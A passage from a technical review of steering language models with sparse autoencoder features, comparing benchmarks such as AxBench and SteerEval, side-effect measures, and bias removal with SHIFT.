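
Given these scores, one would expect fairly clean steering. For each value of each concept, the researchers picked one feature, clamped it to five times its maximum on the training data and added the reconstruction error back. They then used probes on the model's final layer to estimate how the probabilities of all 11 values changed.

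Let $\Delta_i(j)$ be the size of the change in the log-probability of value $j$ when we steer with the feature for value $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{Selectivity}(i) = \frac{\Delta_i(i)}{\sum_j \Delta_i(j)}, \qquad \text{Independence}(i) = \frac{\Delta_i(i)}{\sum_j \Delta_j(i)},$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the other three concepts. Steering towards the past has to make the present less likely, so that change doesn't count. Selectivity is high if the "past" feature changes little except tense. Independence is high if few other features change tense.

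The table gives mean scores from the first version of the paper, followed in brackets by the best score for any single value. "Low" and "high" mean correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

| SAE and model | Selectivity, low | Selectivity, high | Independence, low | Independence, high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU, Pythia | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.50) |
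| ReLU, Gemma | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| TopK, Pythia | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.36 (1.00) |
| TopK, Gemma | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.33 (0.76) |
| Sparse shift, Pythia | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.42 (1.41) |
| Sparse shift, Gemma | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.51) |

These scores can exceed 1. A selectivity of 1 means the unintended changes add up to as much as the intended one, so even most of the best features had sizeable side effects. The means make the side effects look larger than they are, though, because each denominator sums seven to nine values. At a selectivity of 0.3, the average unintended change is around 40% as large as the intended one. The sum also counts some side effects twice, since an edit that makes the passive more likely makes the active less likely.

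Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the cause, because mean scores were generally no worse at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1. The choice of features doesn't explain much either. The first version picked features by their estimated effect on a probe's output. The revised version picks the features that correlate best with the labels, and its mean scores range from 0.23 to 0.84, with a best score of 1.67. Arad and colleagues' work suggests that these features are often not the ones that control the output. Choosing by effect produced larger changes but slightly lower selectivity.

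The model represents the four concepts separately. Each probe on the middle layer was almost perfect on its own concept and at chance on the others. But this doesn't prove that any edit at that layer can change one concept without changing the others.

Some of the side effects may also be reasonable. The concepts are independent in the generated sentences, but not in the text Pythia and Gemma were trained on. Scientific writing often uses the passive, so steering a model towards science could reasonably produce more passives, yet these count as interference in the scores. It can be hard to tell a reasonable side effect from interference. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about buying a box of pencils. With the science feature, it wrote about a girl with congenital heart disease. When the feature came from an SAE trained on data in which science and positive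 sentiment always coincided, Gemma also described the girl as "brave".

### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. They call two features disjoint if the effect of both edits together equals the sum of their separate effects. To test this, they compared that sum with the actual change in log-odds. The $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was between 0.93 and 1.00 in the first version and between 0.98 and 1.00 in the revised one. So two features can have almost no interaction even though each also changes unrelated concepts.

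The effects of two edits can add perfectly even when an edit to one feature also changes the property that the other controls. Suppose the science feature has direction $(1,0)$ and the positive-sentiment feature $(0,1)$. These directions are at right angles, so neither edit changes the strength of the other feature. Now suppose that later layers compute sentiment as $0.6h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the strengths of the two features. Adding 5 units of science raises sentiment by 3, adding 5 units of positive sentiment raises it by 5, and doing both raises it by 8.

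If later computation is roughly linear, the effects of the two edits will add even if their directions overlap. A high $R^2$ is therefore evidence that later layers respond almost linearly to these edits, but not good evidence that the features occupy separate parts of the activation, let alone that they have separate effects.

Additivity is still useful. In the example, we could cancel the unwanted change in sentiment by subtracting 3 units of the positive-sentiment direction. With real features, we would have to measure and correct each side effect, and the corrections have side effects of their own. But if the effects are additive, finding the corrections means solving a set of linear equations.

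The study covers two small models, four concepts and the narrow range of sentences that one grammar can produce. It also estimates each model's likely output from probes instead of scoring the text. Mueller and colleagues present it as a way to find out when and why steering fails, which requires perfect labels. They leave measuring how often it fails to larger benchmarks.

### Building a vector from measured effects

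We can measure a feature's effects when we can't infer them from its label. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, had Gemma 2 2B write 896 short texts while steering with a feature. They then ran the texts through the unsteered model and compared the average feature strengths with those for ordinary output. One feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which makes sense because a year usually comes next.

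Chalnev and colleagues repeated the measurement for 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear function that predicts the change in every feature from the vector:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b .$$

Here $x$ is the vector, $\hat{y}$ lists the predicted changes, and $b$ is the part of the change that doesn't depend on which vector one adds. Before measuring, they scaled each vector so that it made the model's next-token predictions worse by the same amount. To target feature $j$, their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, uses

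$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

and rescales the result to length 1. $M_j$ is the column of $M$ for the target feature, so the first term points in the direction that should raise that feature most. The second term works against the changes that steering tends to cause whatever the vector. The result can differ a lot from the feature's own decoder direction.

The researchers steered the model towards nine topics, starting from "I think". GPT-4o mini rated the texts for topic and coherence. The researchers rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them. The table gives some of the scores at each method's best strength.

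| Topic | SAE feature | Difference in means | SAE-Targeted Steering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| London | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Weddings | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Praise | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Christianity | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Average of all nine | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

London accounts for much of the average gain, but the new method also had the highest score on six other topics. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the new method again had the highest average score, though the difference-in-means method sometimes beat it. At very high strengths, the London vector produced only text about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London, so it had also picked up some unintended content.

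These scores show that targeting measured effects makes steering more effective while keeping the text coherent. They don't show that other concepts stay fixed, because a text can be coherent and on topic but in the wrong tense. The formula also doesn't correct for side effects specific to one target. The method can only target features in the dictionary, so it wouldn't help with most of the missing London boroughs.

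### Forecasting side effects before steering

Chalnev and colleagues' measurements require the model to write hundreds of texts for each vector. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict from statistics available without steering which features would steer with few side effects. These statistics include how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary, how often the feature is active, which features are active with it, and how strongly its direction favours particular output tokens.

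Duan took 300 features from each of four models and added each feature's direction at strength 1 in a range of contexts. Stability measures whether the edit changes next-token scores in the same way across contexts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than a small threshold. Duan then tested whether a linear model could rank unseen features by these two measures. Finally, Duan steered with the features with the best and worst forecasts in new contexts, and divided the collateral by the size of the edit's effect on the output.

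| Model | Rank correlation: stability | Rank correlation: collateral | Stability, best vs worst forecasts | Collateral per unit of effect, best vs worst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 vs 0.21* | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 vs 0.21* | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

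*Not a statistically significant difference.

A rank correlation of about 0.5 is useful for a forecast that takes almost no compute, and it was well above what Duan got from a feature's frequency or typical strength alone. Choosing the features with the best forecasts had a smaller practical benefit, reducing collateral by about a quarter in Llama, 13% in GPT-2 and 4% in Gemma. It improved both measures only in GPT-2. The most informative statistic also differed between models. In GPT-2, for example, it was crowding among feature directions, while for collateral in Llama it was the effect on output tokens. Someone with a new model would have to steer with a few hundred features first to fit the forecast.

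The stability scores for the two larger models, near 0.2, are worrying in themselves because they mean that the same edit pushed the output in largely different directions in different contexts. Even the features with the best forecasts were no more stable.

The final test used only 25 to 32 features per group. Collateral also includes changes in later features that should respond, so a feature for a broad concept may seem to have high collateral because it works as intended. A forecast of low collateral doesn't show whether the feature will produce the behaviour we want.

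### Male professors and female nurses

The strongest evidence that features can separate concepts comes from removing features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier had mostly learned gender. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

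The method for repairing it, SHIFT, has three steps and an optional fourth:

1. Find the features, throughout the model, that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the original training data.
2. Read the texts that activate each one, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Retrain the classifier on the same biased data, with those features still at zero.

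Step 1 yielded 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including one that responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words like "husband" and "née". The features they kept included one that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
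| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of the four groups, such as female professors, the classifier gets wrong most often. With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although SHIFT used no labels for male nurses or female professors.

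No method could have learned the difference from the training labels alone, because a classifier that uses gender fits them as well as one that uses profession. A difference in means between the two groups would mix the two concepts for the same reason. But the SAEs had been trained on about two billion tokens of general text, in which gender and profession vary separately, so learning separate features for them was useful. A person supplied the rest of the missing information by deciding which features were relevant. The researchers could not do the same with neurons, because almost none were interpretable.

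Marks and colleagues also tried to get around the labels without using features. They tested a classifier whose only inputs are the similarities between a biography's activation and the activations for 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It identified the profession correctly 83.3% of the time, but this method also relies on a person to supply the relevant concepts.

SHIFT's success is consistent with the poor selectivity in the four-concept study, because the two edits are very different. If a concept spans ten or more features, removing 55 at once suits it better than clamping one. Setting a feature to zero also gives it a value it often has anyway, while clamping it to five times its maximum puts it far outside its normal range. And SHIFT's classifier only had to distinguish two professions, so an edit that also damaged the model's representations of tense or sentiment could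 have scored just as well.

### Replacing the human judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human judge, and the researchers added Gemma 2 2B and a set of Amazon reviews. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

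$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on the intended task and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ belongs to a classifier trained directly on that task. By this formula, Marks and colleagues' original edit scores 86% before retraining, and removing neurons scores 44%.

The idea also worked on the larger model, where removing up to 50 features from a single SAE made the biased classifier more accurate. Marks and colleagues had needed SAEs at many places in the model. TopK SAEs did better than the basic kind, as did JumpReLU SAEs, which set any feature below a learned threshold to zero. Results were best with 20 to 100 active features per token, whereas in Karvonen's later tests on RAVEL they were best with more than 400. The best SAE for removing a bias may therefore not be the best one for changing a single fact.

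Claude's judgements agreed only moderately with a person's, but this made little difference, since scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. A faster variant drops the judge and picks the features that contribute most to a classifier trained on gender labels. This is a sensible way to compare dictionaries, but it gives up SHIFT's remarkable ability to work without such labels.

Karvonen and colleagues also proposed Targeted Probe Perturbation, which works on any text with several classes. They train a probe for each class, remove the features that matter most to one probe, and check whether its accuracy falls while the other probes' accuracy stays the same. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) interprets a high score as a sign that separate groups of features represent the different concepts. But the probes read the SAE's output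 directly, so they can show that the features are separate only at the point of the edit. Mueller and colleagues found the side effects at the end of the model, after later layers had processed the edit.

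## Feature steering against prompts and fine-tuning in AxBench

Someone who wants a chatbot to bring up a topic can ask it to, so feature steering is worth the trouble only if a prompt or a little fine-tuning can't do the job better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared these options on hundreds of concepts and started a dispute about SAEs that ran well into 2026.

### Concepts, examples and requests

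The concepts are labels of SAE features, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features with machine-written descriptions. Wu's team drew 500 labels from the Gemma Scope SAEs for each of four layers, 10 and 20 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 20 and 31 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Every concept therefore has a feature that supposedly stands for it. If the labels are right, this choice of concepts favours the SAEs, because their dictionaries can't lose points for lacking a concept, the way Claude's dictionaries lacked many London boroughs.

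The other methods need examples, so for each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that include it and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. The difference in means uses both sets, while fine-tuning uses only the responses with the concept. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction is placed before the user's request.

The requests come from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday instructions unrelated to the concepts. For each concept, Wu's team sampled ten requests and steered the responses at 14 strengths. They used five requests to choose the best strength and the other five to score it.

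### Three ratings and one score

A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it relates to the request ($i$), and how fluent it is ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is 0 if any rating is 0. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, who ran the same test, the model had to say "good evening" in French while they amplified a feature for alcohol. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned that excessive drinking is bad for one's health. The ratings were 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score is $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. When they amplified a feature for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. It got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0.

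With an ordinary average, the Beijing answer would have scored 1. More seriously, a fluent and helpful response that never mentioned the concept would have scored 1.33, so a method that did nothing could have got two-thirds of the maximum. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) keeps the zero rule but tells the judge not to lower the fluency rating when a response stops mid-sentence, because the token limit cuts some responses off.

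### Prompting came first

The table gives mean scores for the main methods. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that trains small edits to the activations. ReFT-r1 is a single vector that Wu's team trained to detect a concept and produce it at the same time.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
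| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, for a response with three ratings of 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means at least 83% of the responses steered with SAE features got a zero on at least one rating. Prompting improved a great deal with the larger model, but feature steering did not.

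Labels did not guarantee good steering either. The linear probe learned from the same examples as ReFT-r1 but steered worse than the SAE features. The difference in means had a higher average score than the SAE features but beat them on only 59% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

Wu and colleagues also used the labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. Detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This is direct evidence that a feature can be good at recognizing a concept and bad at producing it. They also warned that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas, which probably made the SAEs look worse than they are.

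### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad and colleagues turned this difference into two scores. Let $L$ be the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most, and let $T$ be the tokens on which the feature is most active in a sample of texts. The input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $L$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, one runs the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplifies the feature strongly. Take the highest-ranked token from $L$ among the model's predictions, and let $r$ be its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

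$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

If the push makes "hair" the most likely next word with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. The "primary" feature described earlier has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The test takes one run of the model per feature and requires no examples of the concept.

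A few features score high on both measures, but they tend to produce words associated with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then steered Gemma 2 9B with AxBench's concepts, leaving out features with low output scores. The lower half of the table repeats AxBench's figures.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
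|---|---:|---:|
| All SAE features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| *AxBench:* SAE features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| *AxBench:* ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| *AxBench:* LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |

In the experiments by Arad's team, filtering raised scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The team report a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct if their best scores are compared with AxBench's. But their scores were much higher than AxBench's even before filtering, perhaps because they sampled different requests or because the judge is unstable. They didn't rerun ReFT-r1 or LoRA, so we don't know how much those methods would have gained from the same change of set-up.

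Filtering out a feature with a low output score also drops its concept from the average, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA still cover all 500 concepts. So the result shows that we can predict with little compute which features will steer well, but it doesn't help someone who wants to steer toward a concept whose feature steers badly.

### Do clearer features steer better?

SAE designers usually try to make features easier to interpret, partly in the hope that such features will also be easier to use. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs for *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability as *SAEBench* does, by how well a feature's description predicts its activity. They then scored each SAE on AxBench by steering with 100 of its features.

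Kendall's $\tau$ between the interpretability and steering rankings of the 90 SAEs was 0.298. This statistic is the share of pairs where the two rankings agree minus the share where they disagree, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token ($\tau = 0.54$), and disappeared among those with 500 or more.

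Wang and colleagues also proposed selecting features by amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens rises or falls. A large change means that the feature strongly affects the output, whatever its label.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
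| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These averages imply gains of 13% to 41% over the output score, less than the 52.5% that Wang's team report. The team also sort the features into tiers, steer with each tier and keep the one that performs best for each SAE, so their choice of features depends partly on the steering results it is supposed to predict.

They found no link between an SAE's interpretability and how much it gained from this selection ($\tau = -0.07$). They concluded that interpretability doesn't matter for the features that steer best, but this goes further than the evidence. If interpretable SAEs steer slightly better before selection and all SAEs gain by similar percentages, the interpretable ones will still steer better afterwards. They also compared whole dictionaries, so their results don't show whether the clearly labelled features within a dictionary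 steer better than the others.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) tests individual features on tasks from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or using only lowercase letters. Xie left the instruction out of the prompt and tried to get the same behaviour by steering Gemma 2 9B. Steering with each of three features whose labels related to JSON produced valid JSON 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time, compared with 67.1% for adding just the word "JSON" to the prompt and 97.6% for steering with a difference in means.

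For lowercase, the two features that Xie found had labels about unrelated things like audio and punctuation. Steering with them worked 91% and 92% of the time, compared with 96% for the difference in means and 80% for asking the model to write in lowercase. So a feature's label doesn't reliably show whether the feature is useful, even when the label fits the task. Prompting also doesn't always work best, although Xie tested only a few kinds of instruction. On mathematical reasoning, Xie found that single features worked better than the difference in means.

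Steering with more features at once still requires choosing which ones to use. Liu and colleagues found that adding more of the top-ranked features doesn't steadily improve steering, because the harm from later features can outweigh the benefit from earlier ones.

### New labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench with a paper arguing that the features were better than their labels. They replaced the Neuronpedia labels with user tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including those on cooking, law, physics and sports.

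For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active. A feature that was active on an unusually large share of tokens in posts tagged "baseball", and rarely elsewhere, was a candidate for the label "baseball". They scored each match with a version of F1 adjusted to make common and rare tags comparable. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. Finally, they clamped each feature at 20 different strengths while the model answered 20 Alpaca-Eval requests.

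On Gemma 2 9B, the features from several forums scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. Features picked at random, with their Neuronpedia labels, scored about as low as Wu's team had found. Prompting still scored higher overall, but it had lost most of its lead on the concept rating. Most of the remaining overall gap must therefore have come from responses that were less fluent or followed the request less closely, which fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as "controlled damage". They could not get good steering from Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs.

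The judge may have underrated some steered responses. Steered with an ornithology feature, the model described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge gave the response a concept score of 0. Steered with a feature for Spain, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish and also got 0. Students in a small trial tended to rate some responses more generously than the model judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

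Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength separately for every feature, which is one possible objection to their reply. They present this as a departure from AxBench, but Wu's team also chose a strength for each concept. Their choice was less noisy than that of Wu's team because they had 20 requests per feature instead of ten. Jørgensen and Hansen also used cross-validation, choosing the strength on some requests and scoring it on others, so the tuning doesn't invalidate the result. It does add work, since testing 20 strengths on 20 requests means rating 400 responses per feature.

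The selection of matches is a more serious problem. They used SAEs with about 131,000 features and tested only the ones that best fitted a tag. This selects for features that steer well, and the new labels account for only part of the effect. Even with their old Neuronpedia labels, the selected features steered better than random ones.

The concepts were also easier. A tag with at least 50 posts is usually a popular topic, such as dinosaurs or Formula 1, and popular topics are more likely to have good features. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on AxBench's concepts. But Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and didn't train LoRA on the new tags. If LoRA would also have scored higher on the easier concepts, the features didn't really match it.

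SAE features can clearly steer better than they did in AxBench. When a concept is common and a feature matches it well, amplifying that feature can make the model bring up the concept almost as reliably as prompting for it. But finding the matching feature took dozens of tagged posts, and anyone who has those can also compute a difference in means or train ReFT-r1. Nobody has compared these methods on the Stack Exchange tags, which would be the fairest test of whether the SAE adds anything.

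Results are worse for arbitrary concepts. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) used AxBench-style ratings on ten concepts, with the best steering strength for each. With SAE features, nine of the ten scored zero at every strength, and the exception was references to JSON. The paper's own method, HARP, finds directions without an SAE. It averaged 0.78 out of 2 for including the concept, but only 0.20 when the score also counted fluency and following the request. Niche concepts therefore seem hard to steer towards even without an SAE, because steering strongly enough to produce them also disrupts the rest of the response.

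### One feature, many effects

Even a feature with a good label and a good match may do different things in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Gemma 2 2B by removing one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts where it was active. Each removal changes the model's scores for all possible next tokens, and the list of changes is a vector. If a feature acts as a simple control, these vectors should point in roughly the same direction across contexts.

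They began with features that mattered for changing a city's country in RAVEL. The table covers those with enough data to analyse.

| SAE | Features analysed | Same direction every time | Varied within a few dimensions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Most of the remaining features had scattered effects or fitted none of the patterns Hoang's team looked for. These features, which the team calls value-like, were supposed to be the easy cases because they concern stable facts.

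By contrast, pointer-like features help carry out an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one task, the prompt contains a string of random words and later repeats part of it, and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps with copying should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its effects can't all be in the same direction. Of the 239 pointer-like features selected, three had effects in a single direction.

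Such features can still be essential. In a task where the model had to learn which random words went with which label, removing nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average.

Adding a fixed direction is therefore a poor way to control copying and similar operations. The evidence against using one to steer topics is weaker than it looks. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should promote different words after "I am the" than after "drive across the", so its effect on the next token should vary even if it always steers the model towards the bridge. Hoang's team also removed features at their natural strength, while steering usually amplifies them well beyond it. But their results fit Duan's finding that the same edit to Gemma or Llama pushed the output in largely different directions in different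 contexts.

### When the method makes a concept look unsteerable

When one vector fails to steer a concept, the method used to compute the vector may be the reason. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) showed how much the choice of method matters on 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The concepts fall into five classes: fears, love of a particular place, personas, academic experts and moods. The study used supervised vectors and no SAE features.

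To get a vector for the fear of marriage, they asked the model to comment on a set of general statements. Half of the prompts began with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. They then looked for the direction that separated the activations of the two halves. Each prompt yields an activation at every token, so they had to choose which to use. All the prompts end with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. The table gives the share of concepts that they steered successfully with each choice.

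| Token used | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marker that opens the header | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
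| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Earlier work on these concepts had used the marker that closes the header, which would have made about half of the concepts seem unsteerable. In the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose a token separately at each layer, using the one with the most attention to the instruction at the start of the prompt. Because the instruction affects some prompts more than others, they also labelled each prompt that contained it by the amount of attention to the instruction, instead of labelling them all as 1. With both changes, they steered about 95% of the concepts.

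This figure isn't comparable with AxBench's scores, because the concepts and the test of success are different, but it suggests that AxBench may underrate some of its supervised vectors. AxBench's difference in means averages over all the tokens in the example responses, including many that have little to do with the concept. Similarly, steering with the wrong SAE feature doesn't show that the dictionary lacks a better one. Failure to steer with either method is therefore weak evidence that the model has no usable direction for the concept.

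### Finding concepts instead of acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much of the disagreement comes from using SAEs for the wrong task. In AxBench, the researcher already knows the concept and wants the model to produce it. Prompting works well for this because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But researchers can't write a prompt for a concept that nobody has thought of. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without anyone specifying them in advance, and a researcher can search it for the ones that predict, for example, which news headlines get the most clicks.

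They therefore advise using SAEs mainly to discover unknown concepts and preferring other tools for acting on known ones. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is more cautious about preferring other tools. It cites several increasingly positive results for known concepts, including those of Arad and colleagues, and says that the negative results need not discourage researchers.

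Once an SAE has revealed an unexpected concept, one can ask for that concept in a prompt, or collect examples of it and train a vector. This approach is sensible for adding a topic to a chatbot's answers, which is the kind of steering AxBench tests, but it is less well suited to removing a concept. In the experiment with professors and nurses, Marks and colleagues used features to discover what a classifier relied on, then switched off those same features. They could not have asked the classifier to ignore gender, because it took no instructions.

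## From a general attitude to an exact word in SteerEval

AxBench mixes broad concepts with narrow ones, so its average scores don't show whether steering gets harder as the target becomes more specific. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, introduced a benchmark called SteerEval that separates the two by stating each aim at three levels. For enthusiasm, the levels are:

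- Level 1: express enthusiasm.
- Level 2: do so with celebratory emphasis, for example with energetic praise where the model would normally give neutral praise.
- Level 3: use the word "hooray".

Another series starts with being more redundant, goes on to paraphrasing each point immediately, and ends with writing "(i.e.,".

### Questions, answers and scores

The main dataset covers language features, sentiment and personality. Each of these three domains has eight concepts per level, and each concept has 105 questions (70 for training, 5 for validation and 30 for testing), for 7,560 questions in total. Each question has one answer that fits the concept and one that shows the opposite, and the two are worded as similarly as possible. A language model wrote the questions and answers, and people reviewed the concepts and a sample of the data.

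The model also rewrote each question so that an ordinary answer would lean towards a different concept. In the example from its instructions, the concept is pride, and a question about how someone succeeded becomes one about the mentors and teammates who helped. Most people would answer the new question with gratitude, so a proud answer is better evidence that the steering worked.

Xu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at one fixed layer per model. They obtained vectors from a difference in means, from principal component analysis (PCA), and from RePS, which trains a vector to express the concept. They chose each vector's strength using the validation questions. For comparison, they prompted the models to express the concept. GPT-4.1 mini rated each response from 0 to 4 on expressing the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic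 mean of the three ratings, as in AxBench.

The table gives Gemma's scores, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The averages that Xu and colleagues quote also include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns. In these averages, the difference in means falls from 2.76 at level 1 to 0.07 at level 3, PCA from 1.67 to 0.05, and RePS from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stays near 3.

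### A cliff at level 3

Steering does well at the two coarser levels. Across the 18 combinations of model, domain and coarse level, the difference in means had a higher concept rating than the prompt without examples in eight, and in five of them it beat a prompt with three examples. For language features at level 1 in Gemma, it scored 3.12 for the concept and the prompt scored 2.53, though the steered model followed the instruction less closely (3.54 against 3.93).

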